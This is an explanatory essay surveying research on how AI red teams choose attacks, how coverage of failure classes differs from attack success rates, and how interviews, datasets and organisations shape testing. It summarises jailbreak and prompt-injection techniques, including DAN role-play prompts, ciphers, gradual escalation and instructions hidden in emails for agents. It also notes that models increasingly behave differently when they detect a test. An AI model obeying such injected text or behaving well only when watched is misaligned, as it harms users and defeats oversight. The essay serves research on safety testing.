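# How Red Teams Choose What to Attack, and Whether Past Incidents Narrow Their Search

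## What red teams look for and what it means to cover a system

A red team is a group of people who look for a system's failures by acting as an attacker or a difficult user would. The organisation that owns the system usually appoints the team, because it wants to find weaknesses before thieves or journalists do. The system may be a battle plan or a bank's computer network, and since about 2022 it has often been an artificial intelligence (AI) model such as a chatbot. A red team never has time to try everything, so its results depend heavily on where it decides to look.

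### From war games to chatbots

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the "red" in red teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red for the enemy. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, place the origin in US exercises during the Cold War, when the enemy was the Soviet Union. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and intelligence failures in Iraq, the US Army opened a school at Fort Leavenworth that taught officers to challenge the assumptions in their own side's plans. Red teaming in this sense need not involve breaking into anything. Micah Zenko's definition, quoted in a book review from NDU Press (2017), includes simulations and alternative analysis as well as probes for weak points, and the Army War College's *Maximize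 Your Returns* still advises commanders to use a red team to find pitfalls in their plans.

Computer security took up the narrower idea. Majumdar and colleagues date this to the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency began to set teams against classified systems. Testers in that field also wrote down a method, the flaw hypothesis methodology. Weissman's *Security Penetration Testing Guideline*, a handbook chapter for the US Naval Research Laboratory, named it as the best available practice. According to UC Davis' *Lecture 23* (2026), a course outline, testers study the system, form hypotheses about its flaws, test them, then generalise from what they find. Some hypotheses come from inconsistencies in the system's interfaces, and others from flaws already found in other systems. ATIS's *flaw hypothesis methodology*, a telecommunications glossary entry, adds that testers rank the suspected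 flaws before testing them, by how probable each one is, how easy it would be to exploit and how much control an attacker would gain.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) was an early call to bring red teams to AI. According to Majumdar and colleagues, few AI researchers without a military or security background had heard of red teaming when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Less than a year later, more than 2,000 volunteers at DEF CON, a hacker conference, were trying to get the largest language models to produce harmful content. By then the work had expanded beyond a security team's search for a way into a system. An AI red team may still do that, but it also provokes the model into hateful, biased or wrong answers, since an ordinary user could set these off by accident.

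Red teamers include employees, outside experts and crowdworkers. Microsoft's in-house team had tested over 100 products by the time of *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). OpenAI brought in more than 50 outside experts before it released GPT-4, mostly from cybersecurity and from the teams that police online platforms. Anthropic once told several hundred crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly". Many attackers are now AI models. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, of which 190 were automated and 38 were carried out by hand.

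### One guess, followed to a finding

In autumn 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran a public exercise with 457 enrolled participants. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes its scenarios, including a film and television assistant that must not reveal spoilers. The attack below is invented but would fit that scenario.

A tester notices that an assistant refuses to say who dies in a series. She guesses that it withholds spoilers only when a question is plainly about the plot, and that a question about the actors will reveal the same information. Her guess is an *attack hypothesis*, a testable guess that a certain kind of input or situation will make the system fail in a certain way. "The assistant is unreliable" is not an attack hypothesis, because no particular test follows from it.

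She picks ten series and asks two questions about each. The assistant refuses all ten times when she asks "Who dies in season three?" When she asks "Which actors left after season three, and why?", it answers seven times that an actor left because the character was killed. She writes this up as a finding, with the exact wording and the three cases where the assistant did not reveal a death. She then asks about award speeches, episode titles and the plots of sequels, and some of the answers give deaths away too. She has found a *failure class*, a group of failures that share a cause or a kind of harm. A developer who blocked only questions about departing actors would leave most of it in place. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, recommend treating an AI weakness that nobody knows how to repair as a class, and each specific attack as a separate vulnerability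 within it. Software security already keeps separate catalogues for classes of weakness and for individual vulnerabilities.

The tester's guess rests on a *threat model*, a written statement of who might cause harm, what they want, what they can do and which parts of the system they can reach. Here that person is a curious viewer with no technical skill who can only type into the chat window. A threat model need not include someone who intends harm. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University describes two threat models from real exercises. In one, an attacker hides instructions in an email so that a company's AI assistant will send out private data. In the other, a member of the public asks a general chatbot a legal question, believes the false answer and acts on it. A team that works only from the email scenario has no reason to test for false legal answers.

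Red teams also use two other kinds of document. A *harm taxonomy* is a list of kinds of harm that a team uses to divide up its testing and sort the results. An *incident report* is a public or internal account of a failure, in use or in testing. Gillespie and colleagues mention a well-known 2024 incident in which Air Canada was held liable for a false statement by its customer-service chatbot. A red team that reads about the case can easily form a hypothesis about its own employer's chatbot. It is less clear whether reading many such reports also makes the team less likely to think of other kinds of failure.

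### Three ways for a test to be broad

People call a red-teaming effort broad or thorough when it produces many successful attacks, uses many techniques for getting past the safeguards, or looks for many kinds of failure. Only the last describes *coverage*, the share of important failure classes that the effort seriously tested for, whether or not it found a failure.

Using a variety of attack techniques doesn't guarantee that a red team tests for a variety of harms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research by over 100 experts, illustrates four techniques: writing a request in a cipher such as Morse code, priming the model with examples of compliance, asking in a language that is rare in the training data, and splitting a task into innocent-looking parts. These techniques have little in common, but three of the four illustrations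 ask for instructions for a bomb.

The table below compares three imaginary teams that test the film assistant. Its developer has listed eight failure classes, including spoilers, invented facts, unsuitable recommendations to children and leaks of other people's viewing history.

| Team | Successful attacks | Techniques used | Failure classes seriously tried (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 400 | 2 | 1 |
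| Birch | 90 | 15 | 1 |
| Cedar | 12 | 4 | 7 |

Ash has run the same two tricks on hundreds of series, and every success has been a spoiler. Birch's methods have been more inventive, but it has also extracted only spoilers. Each has covered one eighth of the classes. Cedar has covered seven eighths, even if it found no failures in some of them. Ranking the teams by successes would put Cedar last, although it has the most coverage.

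A large number of successful attacks is useful because developers need specific examples of failure to train a model against. Bengio and colleagues cite a project that crowd-sourced over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, but that total doesn't show how many classes of failure the attackers tried. UC Davis (2025) similarly tells security students that a penetration study is useful for its documentation and conclusions, including whether flaws are endemic, rather than for whether the break-in succeeded. Majumdar and colleagues also warn against treating red teaming as a contest to capture "gotcha" flags.

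Many reports instead give an attack success rate, the proportion of tests that the system failed. This corrects for the amount of testing but does not show how wide a range the tests covered. The rate can also be wrong if attacks are misjudged. More than half of the testing tools that CSET examined can use another AI model to judge whether an attack succeeded, and CSET found no discussion in their documentation of how reliable those judgements are.

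Coverage is harder to measure than the fractions above suggest. Somebody has to decide which classes matter, how broad each one is, and how much effort counts as a serious try; one half-hearted prompt should not. The taxonomy that Feffer and colleagues used has physical harm at one level, loss of life below it, and specific harms below that, so a team could tick off "physical harm" after testing a single narrow case. The list of classes can also be incomplete. If the film company's list of eight leaves out four classes that matter, Cedar has tried seven of twelve, or 58%, rather than the 88% in its records. Kennedy and colleagues, who describe coverage as a view of the whole "harm surface", report a similar complaint that in-house teams favour the developer's classification of harms over classifications that users might come up with.

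### Who is on the team, and what they are told

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues write that the red team's composition and instructions, the number of attack rounds, and the model's access to tools can significantly influence the outcome of a test, including the "risk surface covered". The 2025 edition made nearly the same statement and listed questions for organisers to settle, such as which threat model the exercise recreates and which vulnerability it aims to find. Both editions summarise other people's research, and neither quantifies the effect.

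Feffer and colleagues give figures, but only for the effect of instructions. They took five real sets of instructions, from organisations such as Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, and had a language model rewrite each for three domains of harm and three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. The same AI attacker then used each version against five target models, making 22,500 attacks in all. In their statistical model, changing the domain of harm shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. More detail about the harm did not consistently raise the success rate, which was 18.3% when the instructions named only the broad domain, 16.1% when they named a subdomain and 17.3% when they named a specific harm as well.

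The two factors are rough because they are based on three domains and five targets. The attackers were also AI models, so applying the results to human testers is an inference. And the experiment measured success rates, the measure on which team Ash did so well. The researchers' conclusion that coverage is largely a design decision rests more on the argument that an exercise cannot show a harm is absent if nobody told the testers to look for it than on these numbers.

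Telling red teams to look for everything would not be enough. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), an earlier survey by some of the same researchers, describes a trade-off between specific instructions, which narrow the search, and minimal ones, which may lead testers to miss risks that arise in real use. The red teams in that survey seemed aware that they would not explore the entire risk surface.

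### Why finding nothing is weak evidence

A red team can prove that a failure exists by triggering it, but an unsuccessful attack mostly shows that this attack did not work on this occasion. Bengio and colleagues write that "the absence of identified risks does not imply that those risks are low". They add that bugs frequently escape detection, particularly when a team has limited access or resources.

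CSET compares red teaming to a bank hiring people to break into its vault. If the bank gives them lockpicks and rope and they fail, it learns something about its locks, but not whether someone could persuade an employee to open the door.

With AI systems, there are further reasons why a red team might miss failures that exist. Some failures emerge only in rare situations, and Sinha and colleagues note that it is often unclear how to find them. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so a model that behaves well in a test may not do so in real use.

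How much a clean result should reassure anyone depends on how likely the team was to find the failure if it was there. Suppose a failure class has a 50% chance of containing a serious failure. If the team would catch such a failure nine times in ten, a clean test lowers that probability to about 9%. If the team would catch it three times in ten, the probability is still about 41%. If nobody tested the class, it stays at 50%. For a starting probability *p* and a chance of detection *d*, the probability after a clean test is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*), provided the team raises no false alarms. Red teams seldom know *d*, though they can use statistical methods to try to estimate what they have missed.

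A failure can escape at any of four steps. First, testers come up with ideas, and may not think of the attack. Second, the organisation decides which ideas are worth the time and drops the others. Third, the team runs the tests, perhaps with too few attempts or a judge that misreads the answers. Fourth, gaps remain, some of them known to the team and some not. Little has been published about how the early decisions are made. Sinha and colleagues discuss a set of 99 AI red-teaming papers, none of which reported a planning stage before the engagement or a vulnerability analysis stage. Gillespie and colleagues write that what little the public knows about AI red teaming has come from the industry's own promotional material, and that outside researchers have little opportunity to study commercial red teams. Interviews with testers can provide some of the missing information.

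## How individual testers come up with attack ideas

*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) is one of the most detailed accounts of how people think up attacks on language models. It describes 28 interviews from December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, when formal red teams for such models barely existed. Some of the interviewees attacked models for a living, but most did it in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun.

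### Who the researchers spoke to

The researchers first approached the people who were most active in online discussions of *jailbreaking*, which means wording a request so that a model ignores its restrictions. They then asked each interviewee to suggest others. The 28 interviewees included technology company employees, academics, students, an artist, a game designer and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Twenty-four were men. The researchers approached twelve people who were not men, but only four agreed to take part. Recruiting through online discussions and referrals favours people who share their attacks publicly, so the study may overstate how much testers in general borrow from one another.

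The interviews lasted just under an hour on average. After the first one, the researchers began asking participants to share their screens and attack a model while talking, which gave some direct evidence of how they work. The researchers then labelled over 2,000 passages from the recordings and built a theory from the labels, a method known as grounded theory. The method is meant to discover what people do rather than count how many do it, and the researchers mostly avoid exact numbers. They use "many" to mean between 7 and 13 of the 28 participants. The study is therefore better evidence that a source of ideas exists than of how common it is.

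From these accounts the researchers drew up a list of 12 strategies in five families, with 35 more specific techniques beneath them.

| Family | Strategies | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Code and encoding; prompt injection; stylizing | Puts the request into code or a cipher, inserts text that overrides the developer's instructions, or changes the tone |
| Rhetoric | Persuasion and manipulation; Socratic questioning | Distracts the model, asks for a little more each time, or asks naive questions that may bring out prejudice |
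| Possible worlds | Emulations; world building | Has the model imitate a computer, or describes a world where the forbidden act is acceptable |
| Fictionalizing | Switching genres; re-storying; roleplaying | Asks for a poem or a game, redirects a story, or gives the model a character to play |
| Stratagems | Scattershot; meta-prompting | Requests new answers until one works, or asks the model for help in attacking it |

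These are all ways of getting a model to produce something, and they are little help in deciding which harms to look for. The researchers say the list includes everything these participants described, but they do not claim it is complete.

### Curiosity, accidents and hunches

Many attacks began as idle questions. One participant would wonder whether a model would do a certain thing, start trying variations, and end up spending an hour or two on something he never meant to test. Others set themselves challenges, such as getting a model to suggest crimes or explain how to raise the dead. Another participant said he was full of ideas as soon as someone gave him a goal. Organised exercises supply goals and sometimes ideas as well. Feffer and colleagues found that instructions for human red teamers typically open with an objective and may suggest topics and ways to attack.

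Testers found some failures almost by accident. One participant testing a counselling model told it about some everyday problems, and it replied that he should probably kill himself. He had not needed a trick to get past a safeguard, so a tester working through the 12 strategies might well have missed this failure.

Testers also relied on intuition. One told Inie and colleagues that much of his skill lay in "snap judgments about what techniques will work". He and others rarely planned a whole attack before starting. They tried something, then changed their idea in response to the answer. The flaw hypothesis methodology, with its ranked list of suspicions, is much more orderly. A few participants did use a similar approach. One made a grid of 10 or 20 kinds of attack against attributes such as race, age and disability, then tested the combinations to see where the model was more likely to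 fail.

Intuition plays a similar part in ordinary computer security. *Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023), an interview study of professional hackers, reports that they often explored by intuition. In several areas, they had a mental model of how the software should behave and looked for operations that would make it do something else. They attributed their intuition to earlier tests, hacking competitions, past work for the same client or industry, and experience building similar software.

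A person attacking a language model has less to go on, because it is harder to say what the model should do with a given sentence. Several of Inie and colleagues' participants compared the work to magic or alchemy. One rejected the word "toolbox" for his techniques because people usually know what a tool does. He said he had something more like a pile of powders and potions with unknown contents.

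### How testers picture the model

The researchers also collected participants' metaphors. The most common was a fortress, with guards to bypass and back doors to find. The next was an object to push towards an outcome or into a corner. Other participants spoke of steering a vehicle, bending a material or invoking a spirit.

How testers picture a model plausibly affects which attacks come to mind. Someone who imagines a wall will probably look for a gap in it, while someone who imagines pushing an object may think of moving the model a little at a time. The interviews contain only a few direct examples. One participant said that people who treated models like deities drew on patterns from religious services when writing prompts. Another imagined writing for a diligent person with a high school education who could not ask questions. He looked for faults in the output and reworded his instructions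 to fix them.

Inie and colleagues cite earlier research on how metaphors can suggest new solutions and also influence reasoning without people noticing. The fortress metaphor is about an intruder who wants something forbidden, so it leaves out users like the man who described his problems to the counselling model without seeking anything forbidden.

### Copying and altering other people's attacks

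Participants described getting ideas from one another more fully than any other source. One said the active community was "at most like a dozen people on Twitter", who adopted each other's ideas or played with the same idea repeatedly, as in improvised theatre. Another, who had published a large collection of attacks, stressed that most of them were other people's. A member of a professional red team said the team had first approached language models with a method from academic research, then started over and done what Twitter users were doing. Red teamers from different employers could also talk in an invitation-only discussion group.

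Borrowing of this kind can expose failures that a system's owner has not considered. Someone showed one participant a website that wrote and illustrated children's stories from a short description. The participant explained prompt injection, in which a user's text overrides the developer's instructions. The other person tried it, and the site produced pictures of beheadings. They only needed to think of trying a known technique on this site.

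Sharing also gives people reasons to work on the same things. Participants mentioned getting social credit for posting a good example, and one had written a joke request to ChatGPT that about 100,000 people saw. Readers can easily understand a striking success from a screenshot and modify it. Tests that found nothing are less interesting to post, so people who learn from these posts will mostly see the attacks that worked.

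In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) collected 448 jailbreak prompts from forums, code repositories and chat groups and sorted them into ten patterns across five categories. The collection includes many versions of a famous prompt called DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", which asks the model to play a character without restrictions. Many of these versions differed only in the character's name and worked about equally well. A team that counted each one as a new idea would greatly overstate the variety of its testing.

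### An experiment without examples

Yu and colleagues then watched 92 people try to write jailbreaks. They recruited participants through social media and word of mouth and asked them to rate their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. The study calls the half who rated themselves 5 or lower novices and the half who rated themselves 6 or higher experts. In each group, 23 of the 46 people could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts. Everyone tried to get GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, to write as detailed a fake news story as possible, and they could make as many attempts as they liked. The researchers explained what a jailbreak was but gave no examples, to avoid influencing what people wrote.

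The researchers grouped what people did into three themes: asking directly, resembling existing prompts, and getting help from an AI model. Thirty-nine of the 46 novices asked directly for the fake story at some point, compared with 11 of the experts, and these requests all failed. Among the experts, 41 imitated existing jailbreaks to some degree, often using the same keywords and names for the imaginary model. (The paper reports 95.3%, but 41 out of 46 is 89%.) The researchers had not shown them any examples, so they must have learned about these jailbreaks elsewhere.

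Novices came up with some of the same strategies by themselves. Yu and colleagues write that the novices' prompts were "even more diverse", possibly because earlier examples had influenced them less. Some participants claimed that the fake story was needed to protect somebody, a pattern the researchers had not found in their collection. Every participant who tried this succeeded at least once.

This study provides the most direct evidence from AI testing that familiarity with published attacks might narrow a person's ideas, but the evidence is not strong. The researchers judged diversity by reading the prompts and report no measurement of it. Participants rated themselves, and few chose 8 or above, so the study reveals little about real specialists. The experts may also have imitated known jailbreaks because they expected them to work. That expectation had some basis, since the expert groups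 tended to get more detailed stories and more successes overall, while some novices failed every time. Finally, everyone was trying to produce the same harm, a fake news story. The novices may have found more ways to get one, but the experiment could not show whether they would have thought of more kinds of failure.

Similar ideas do not prove that one tester copied another, either. In a survey after the experiment, a participant suggested leading the model gradually from a harmless request to a harmful one. Yu and colleagues present this as different from existing methods, and it did not work when they briefly tested it. But participants in Inie and colleagues' study had already described the same approach. One had asked a model how to make more paper clips, then increased his demands until it produced instructions for turning all matter on Earth into them. People can evidently reach the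 same idea separately, perhaps because they already know how to persuade other people.

Help from ChatGPT did not lead to a statistically significant improvement in participants' best results. Nine of the 46 people who could use it asked it to write the attack for them, and it refused. It did fulfill smaller requests, for excuses a criminal might give or for imaginary situations, but some of its suggestions already appeared in jailbreaks. An AI assistant can therefore also lead testers to familiar ideas.

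### What experience changes

Older research on software security suggests that experience can widen a search. In *Hackers vs. Testers*, Votipka, Stevens and colleagues (2018) interviewed 25 people who look for vulnerabilities, including software testers at companies and independent hackers. The two groups described similar steps but got different results, which the researchers attribute largely to experience. Hackers had typically seen a wider variety of vulnerabilities than testers had, through different jobs, hacking exercises, their communities and reports of bugs found by others.

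This seems to conflict with what Yu and colleagues suspected about their experts, but both may be true. The hackers had learned from many kinds of vulnerability, whereas someone who has read 50 versions of the DAN prompt has seen only one idea. If that explanation is right, reading more published cases need not narrow a tester's thinking, as long as the cases are varied. Neither study tested this, and the hackers were attacking conventional software, so applying the result to AI red teams is an inference.

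Experience can also keep testers searching the same area. *Understanding Hackers' Work* notes that after someone finds a vulnerability in one area, extra attention to that area often reveals several more. Staying there makes sense if bugs cluster, but it leaves less time to search elsewhere.

A tester's professional background also influences the search. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), an interview study, found that practitioners held two main views of red teaming, depending on their training and research backgrounds. One view is that the job is to search an enormous space of possible prompts for the ones that succeed. One practitioner with this view said coverage meant trying to "cover the whole space of possible queries". Testers who think this way will tend to look for untried prompts, which may or may not lead to a harm that nobody has considered.

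### Watching testers at work

Some newer studies observe testers or analyse their attacks instead of relying on testers' memories. For *PersonaTeaming* (2026), researchers asked 11 people who red-team generative AI in industry to think aloud while they worked. They spent about 10 minutes rewriting three supplied prompts by hand, then about 10 minutes using software that offered a menu of risk categories and attack styles. For the last half hour, they wrote *personas* (short descriptions of people), which the software used to produce new versions of prompts.

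The menu gave participants ideas. One said seeing an example of the "social engineering" style helped them understand how to rewrite prompts, and another wished the categories had been available from the start. The personas surprised participants more. One participant wrote a persona of a product designer, and the software responded with a request for a speech that would undermine the needs of disabled users. The model complied. All 11 participants said they would not have thought of the directions the software took, even though they had written the personas themselves.

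The study also found one reason testers may drop an idea before anyone else sees it. Ten of the 11 wrote at least one persona about themselves, and people writing in the first person were more reluctant to push towards harmful content. One said that writing "I" felt too close and that they "kept pulling back". Inventing a character made it easier to continue. An interviewer who asked only about successful attacks would probably not hear about this self-censorship.

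These observations come from sessions of less than an hour, in a study run by the software's own developers. Everyone used the three methods in the same order, so practice may explain some of the difference between them. The participants also began with prompts that already named a harm, so the researchers mostly saw people altering attacks and had little chance to see how somebody first suspects a new kind of failure.

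Records from a public competition give a larger but less detailed view of attacks on AI agents, models that can use tools and act on a user's behalf. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) analyses attempts to plant harmful instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email. An AI model labelled each attempt with up to eight strategies, producing over 150,000 labels. A second model then merged similar strategies and the researchers checked the result, which left 27 strategies. The average attempt used about four of them. Two of the most effective were forms of social engineering that researchers had been discussing for some time.

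Although the targets had changed since 2022, some of the old ideas still worked. This fits Inie and colleagues' remark that specific techniques usually go out of date sooner than the strategies behind them. After an attack becomes public, developers block it and testers have to alter it, but they can often keep the basic approach. The competition data cannot show whether a contestant copied a strategy or thought of it independently. Reducing so many labels to 27 may also have hidden some unusual ideas, because an odd attack had to fit one of the available categories or be dropped.

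### What interviews cannot show

People can't reliably say where their own ideas came from. A tester may remember having an intuition and forget the post he read a week earlier, or credit a well-known example for something he would have thought of anyway. Most of Inie and colleagues' participants had no organised record of their prompts or the answers, so they could not easily have checked their recollections. One described his system as notes, documents and whatever he could remember.

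Testers' accounts also depend on the questions they are asked. *Organization Matters* (2025) asked red teamers to explain their strategies for testing and mitigating harmful content, in interviews that averaged 46 minutes. Such a question encourages a general description, which is likely to be tidier than the work itself. Live demonstrations help, but testers who know they are being watched may choose attacks they expect to succeed. Interviews also can't reveal attack ideas that never occurred to the tester.

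The main study is also dated. The journal version, *Summon a demon and bind it*, came out in January 2025, two years after the interviews, and describes its findings as a snapshot of late 2022 and early 2023. Many of the techniques participants demonstrated had already stopped working on the most popular models. Agents that browse the web and send messages can be attacked in many more places than the chat windows most participants were using.

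Inie and colleagues argue that the underlying thinking has lasted, noting that most categories in later lists of attacks overlap with theirs. The overlap gives their claim some support, but the evidence is not fully independent. Yu and colleagues took their prompts from Reddit, Discord and similar places, and Inie and colleagues found their participants through the same sort of online community. If a small number of people started many of the attacks in circulation, researchers who study that community will keep finding the same strategies, even if other good ones exist. Interviews with volunteers also reveal little about what happens to an idea inside a company, where employers limit what testers may try.

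## How organisations decide which ideas get tested

Unlike a hobbyist, who can try an idea for an attack right away, someone who tests for an employer has to fit it into a scope, timetable and budget set by other people. A manager may also rule the idea out or stop the test halfway. The most detailed account of these decisions comes from China. *Organization Matters*, by Ren, Cheon and Li, draws on interviews with 17 people from 17 organisations.

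The first two interviews were pilots, and the formal study used the other 15. Six of those 15 people worked inside technology companies, five were university researchers, two worked for independent red-teaming firms and two were on government projects. More than half had been red teaming for less than a year. The researchers found them through social media and referrals, so this study, like Inie and colleagues', cannot show how common its findings are. They also interviewed only one person from each organisation, so they could not compare anyone's account with a colleague's.

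### Working from a list

One interviewee worked for a social media company whose AI system wrote comments beneath users' posts. Each of the four people on his team watched for a different set of keywords, and the team's coordination meetings covered only those words. Another interviewee, an outside expert, tested a government chatbot. He received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and by firms that monitor public opinion online, and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would produce any of them.

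Lists like these make it easy to divide up the work and to show a regulator that it was done. They can also make the testing look broader than it is. Five thousand terms may cover only one kind of failure, the output of forbidden words. A chatbot that recommended a dangerous dose of medicine in ordinary language would pass every test.

Ren and colleagues use the term "organizational mediocracy" for companies that deal with only the worst cases, to keep regulators away. A red teamer at an e-commerce company said her company would aim to be the second least compliant in AI safety. She thought regulators were unlikely to single it out, and that being the safest would make the product worse for customers.

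There is slight experimental evidence that spelling out the target can make attacks less successful. In simulations by Feffer and colleagues, AI attackers succeeded less often when the instructions explicitly defined harm. Again, this is a success rate and doesn't measure coverage.

Few of the Chinese red teamers had any user research to check their lists against. When Ren and colleagues asked whom they were trying to protect, they gave vague answers: teenagers, people who believe things easily, the platform's customers. One company recruited users, but it sought especially aggressive ones to join the professional testers as extra attackers. Another company brought in psychologists to help with an AI therapy product. They suggested questionnaires that work well in a clinic, but they could not predict how people would react when an AI system asked the questions, and some users found them confusing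 or annoying.

### Testing a finished product

Eleven interviewees described testing that began after the software had been built, and four described testing just before public release. By that stage, a finding that requires a redesign is expensive and may delay the launch. It is also unwelcome to the *blue team*, who defend the system and often built it too.

A contractor recalled that on the fifth day of one test, his boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win to avoid trouble later. Another contractor's team got into a weather prediction system through a back door, paused the sensors connected to it, and made up reports of weather disasters. The leaders at first thought the reports might be good publicity on social media. Later they were furious and ordered the attacks to stop, although the defenders had no way to fix the weakness.

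Red teams often had little power to resist. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers on the blue team. At another organisation, the whole red team was four part-time interns. Such testers may well learn which findings are welcome and look for problems that a filter could fix, though the interviews contain little direct evidence that testers censored their own ideas for this reason.

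Ren and colleagues recommend starting red-team tests while the design can still change. Serious findings would then be easier to act on, but the team would have to repeat many of the tests, since later training can change how a model behaves. An outside standard can also help a red team get its findings taken seriously. A tester of a virtual make-up and clothing app said that early results fell short of what Apple required for its App Store, which put the company under a lot of pressure. Her colleagues joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides.

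### What insiders know, and what one manager ruled out

Closeness to the developers can influence a tester's ideas even without explicit instructions. One interviewee said that red teamers who know how a model was trained tend to look for bugs that follow from the training. He said they walk into the developers' "defense trap" and become less creative. Ren and colleagues treat this as a form of inertia. However, the interviewee was a university researcher, and the study did not compare what insiders and outsiders found.

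Inside knowledge can also suggest a good test. Someone who knows that a model had its safety training only in English has an obvious reason to attack it in other languages, which an outsider might not think to do. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* reports that Microsoft's red team ran such a test on the company's Phi-3.5 models and found that their refusals carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch.

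The expert with the long list of terms said his manager told the testers to use their imaginations, because engineers would already have fixed any working attack that was documented online. This account runs against the idea that known attacks narrow a search, but Ren and colleagues still class the testers' behaviour as inertia because they gave up methods that might have worked. Ren and colleagues add that defenders who see a taxonomy of attacks in advance strengthen the system against the attacks it lists, which gives testers another reason to prefer new ones.

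The manager's assumption was risky. Sinha and colleagues mention that Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about a technique for extracting training data. OpenAI patched the vulnerability, but Google later released models that had it too. A team that skips published attacks also leaves out the attacks that criminals can copy most easily.

It is unclear how strongly the story supports the idea of a wider search, since it is one man's recollection of one manager. If the instruction applied to the same project as the list of terms, the testers could invent new methods but still had to target the same forbidden words, so they might have become more inventive without covering any more failure classes.

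### Choices inherited from datasets

Many testers start with a set of attack prompts that somebody else wrote. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* draws on interviews with 22 people who work with such datasets. Twelve had created their own and ten had reused existing ones. The study is mainly about academic practice, because 15 participants were PhD students and only three of the 16 people invited from industry accepted. But the researchers selected candidates partly by how often others had downloaded or cited the candidates' work, so some of these datasets probably influence testing elsewhere.

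Participants had sensible reasons for reusing data. Sometimes little else was available, and using the same prompts as earlier papers allowed a fair comparison with them. But reusing a project's data also means adopting its definition of harm. One participant used BeaverTails, a dataset with 14 categories of harm. It listed more than 100 harmful actions, but he found that most repeated the same actions in different words. Another participant had the same complaint about AdvBench, a popular collection of harmful requests.

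Testers make further choices when they select prompts from an existing dataset. One participant focused on illegal suggestions because he thought they were more serious than fake news about celebrities. Another removed 100 prompts about copyright from a benchmark because he disagreed with their labels. A third used one automatic tool to find hostile prompts and another to keep only those that had produced unsafe answers, so his tests excluded any harm that the tools had missed. Each choice may be reasonable, but people who reuse the selected prompts may not know what was left out or why.

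Teams that write a new dataset still have to choose what to include. One team that wanted to test for stigma collected examples from people and papers, then kept only those that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. Participants who collected real conversations also had to sort them. One set out 22 categories before testing started, which ensured that planned topics got attention. Another read the conversations first and then grouped them into six kinds of risk. Reading first makes it easier to notice unexpected risks, but the grouping depends heavily on one researcher's judgement.

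Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conclude that practitioners tend to neglect context. Nineteen of the 22 participants tested single prompts, and three tested longer conversations, where a user can reveal a harmful purpose gradually. The researchers cite Singhania and colleagues, who found that some models were 71% more vulnerable after five turns of conversation in English. Participants also tended to consider risks to people in general, without asking how those risks might affect a child or an older person. None had worked on red teaming with an expert from outside computer science.

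According to the same paper's literature review, red teaming tends to cover risks that are easily measured, that matter for regulation or that reflect high-profile public controversies. This is not one of the paper's findings, because the interviews did not set out to test it. The closest evidence from the interviews is that a few participants became interested in red teaming after seeing users share jailbreaks online. That supports the idea that public examples attract researchers, but it does not show that the examples made them ignore other risks.

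Sometimes a model's supplier decides what can be tested. One participant's laboratory lost access to OpenAI's models because its red-teaming study had generated harmful content, which broke the terms of use. Another participant said that paying for each query makes an inefficient search expensive.

### What Microsoft and OpenAI say they do

Companies' own accounts describe a more orderly process. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Microsoft's red team recommends starting with a harm the system could cause and working backwards to how someone could bring it about. The team thinks that starting with a favourite attack is less likely to produce findings that matter outside the test.

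The team anticipates harms by asking what the system can do and where people will use it. A small model may be unable to read base64, a way of encoding text as a string of letters, digits and symbols, so testing it with base64 attacks would probably waste time. The same model could help one customer write stories and another summarise patients' medical records, and the medical use carries far more risk.

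The team then describes each scenario by naming the system, the person using it, the methods, the weakness and the eventual impact. In one operation, testers posed as distressed users in conversations with a chatbot, including someone who had lost a loved one. In another, they asked an image generator for pictures of people such as a secretary and a boss without mentioning gender. They sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. The team thinks harmful content is probably worse when it reaches an innocent user than when someone extracts it on purpose, and observes that most safety research assumes a hostile user.

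Microsoft's testers also prioritise simple methods, because real attackers use them. They cite Apruzzese and colleagues, who examined 100 web pages that may have been designed to fool a phishing detector and found tricks such as cropping and stretching logos. The testers got a model to help with illegal activities by writing the instructions on top of a picture. In a video-processing application, they found an outdated piece of ordinary software that could have given an attacker access to internal resources. A team that tested only the AI model would have missed it. Majumdar and colleagues think the field as a whole concentrates on models and pays too little attention to the applications and social settings around them.

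Working backwards from harms should discourage a team from collecting hundreds of attacks that all lead to the same result, but somebody still has to think of the harm. Microsoft's red team defines categories of harmful content with the company's Office of Responsible AI, following a company standard. It leaves routine safety benchmarks to partner teams and spends some of its own time on unfamiliar risks. For example, when newer models seemed likely to be more persuasive, it connected one to speech software to see whether the two could run a telephone-style scam.

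This is a company's description of its own work, with five cases it chose as illustrations. It doesn't record which ideas the team rejected or compare the team with one that started from attacks. The advice is plausible, but the number of products tested is not evidence that following it finds more failures.

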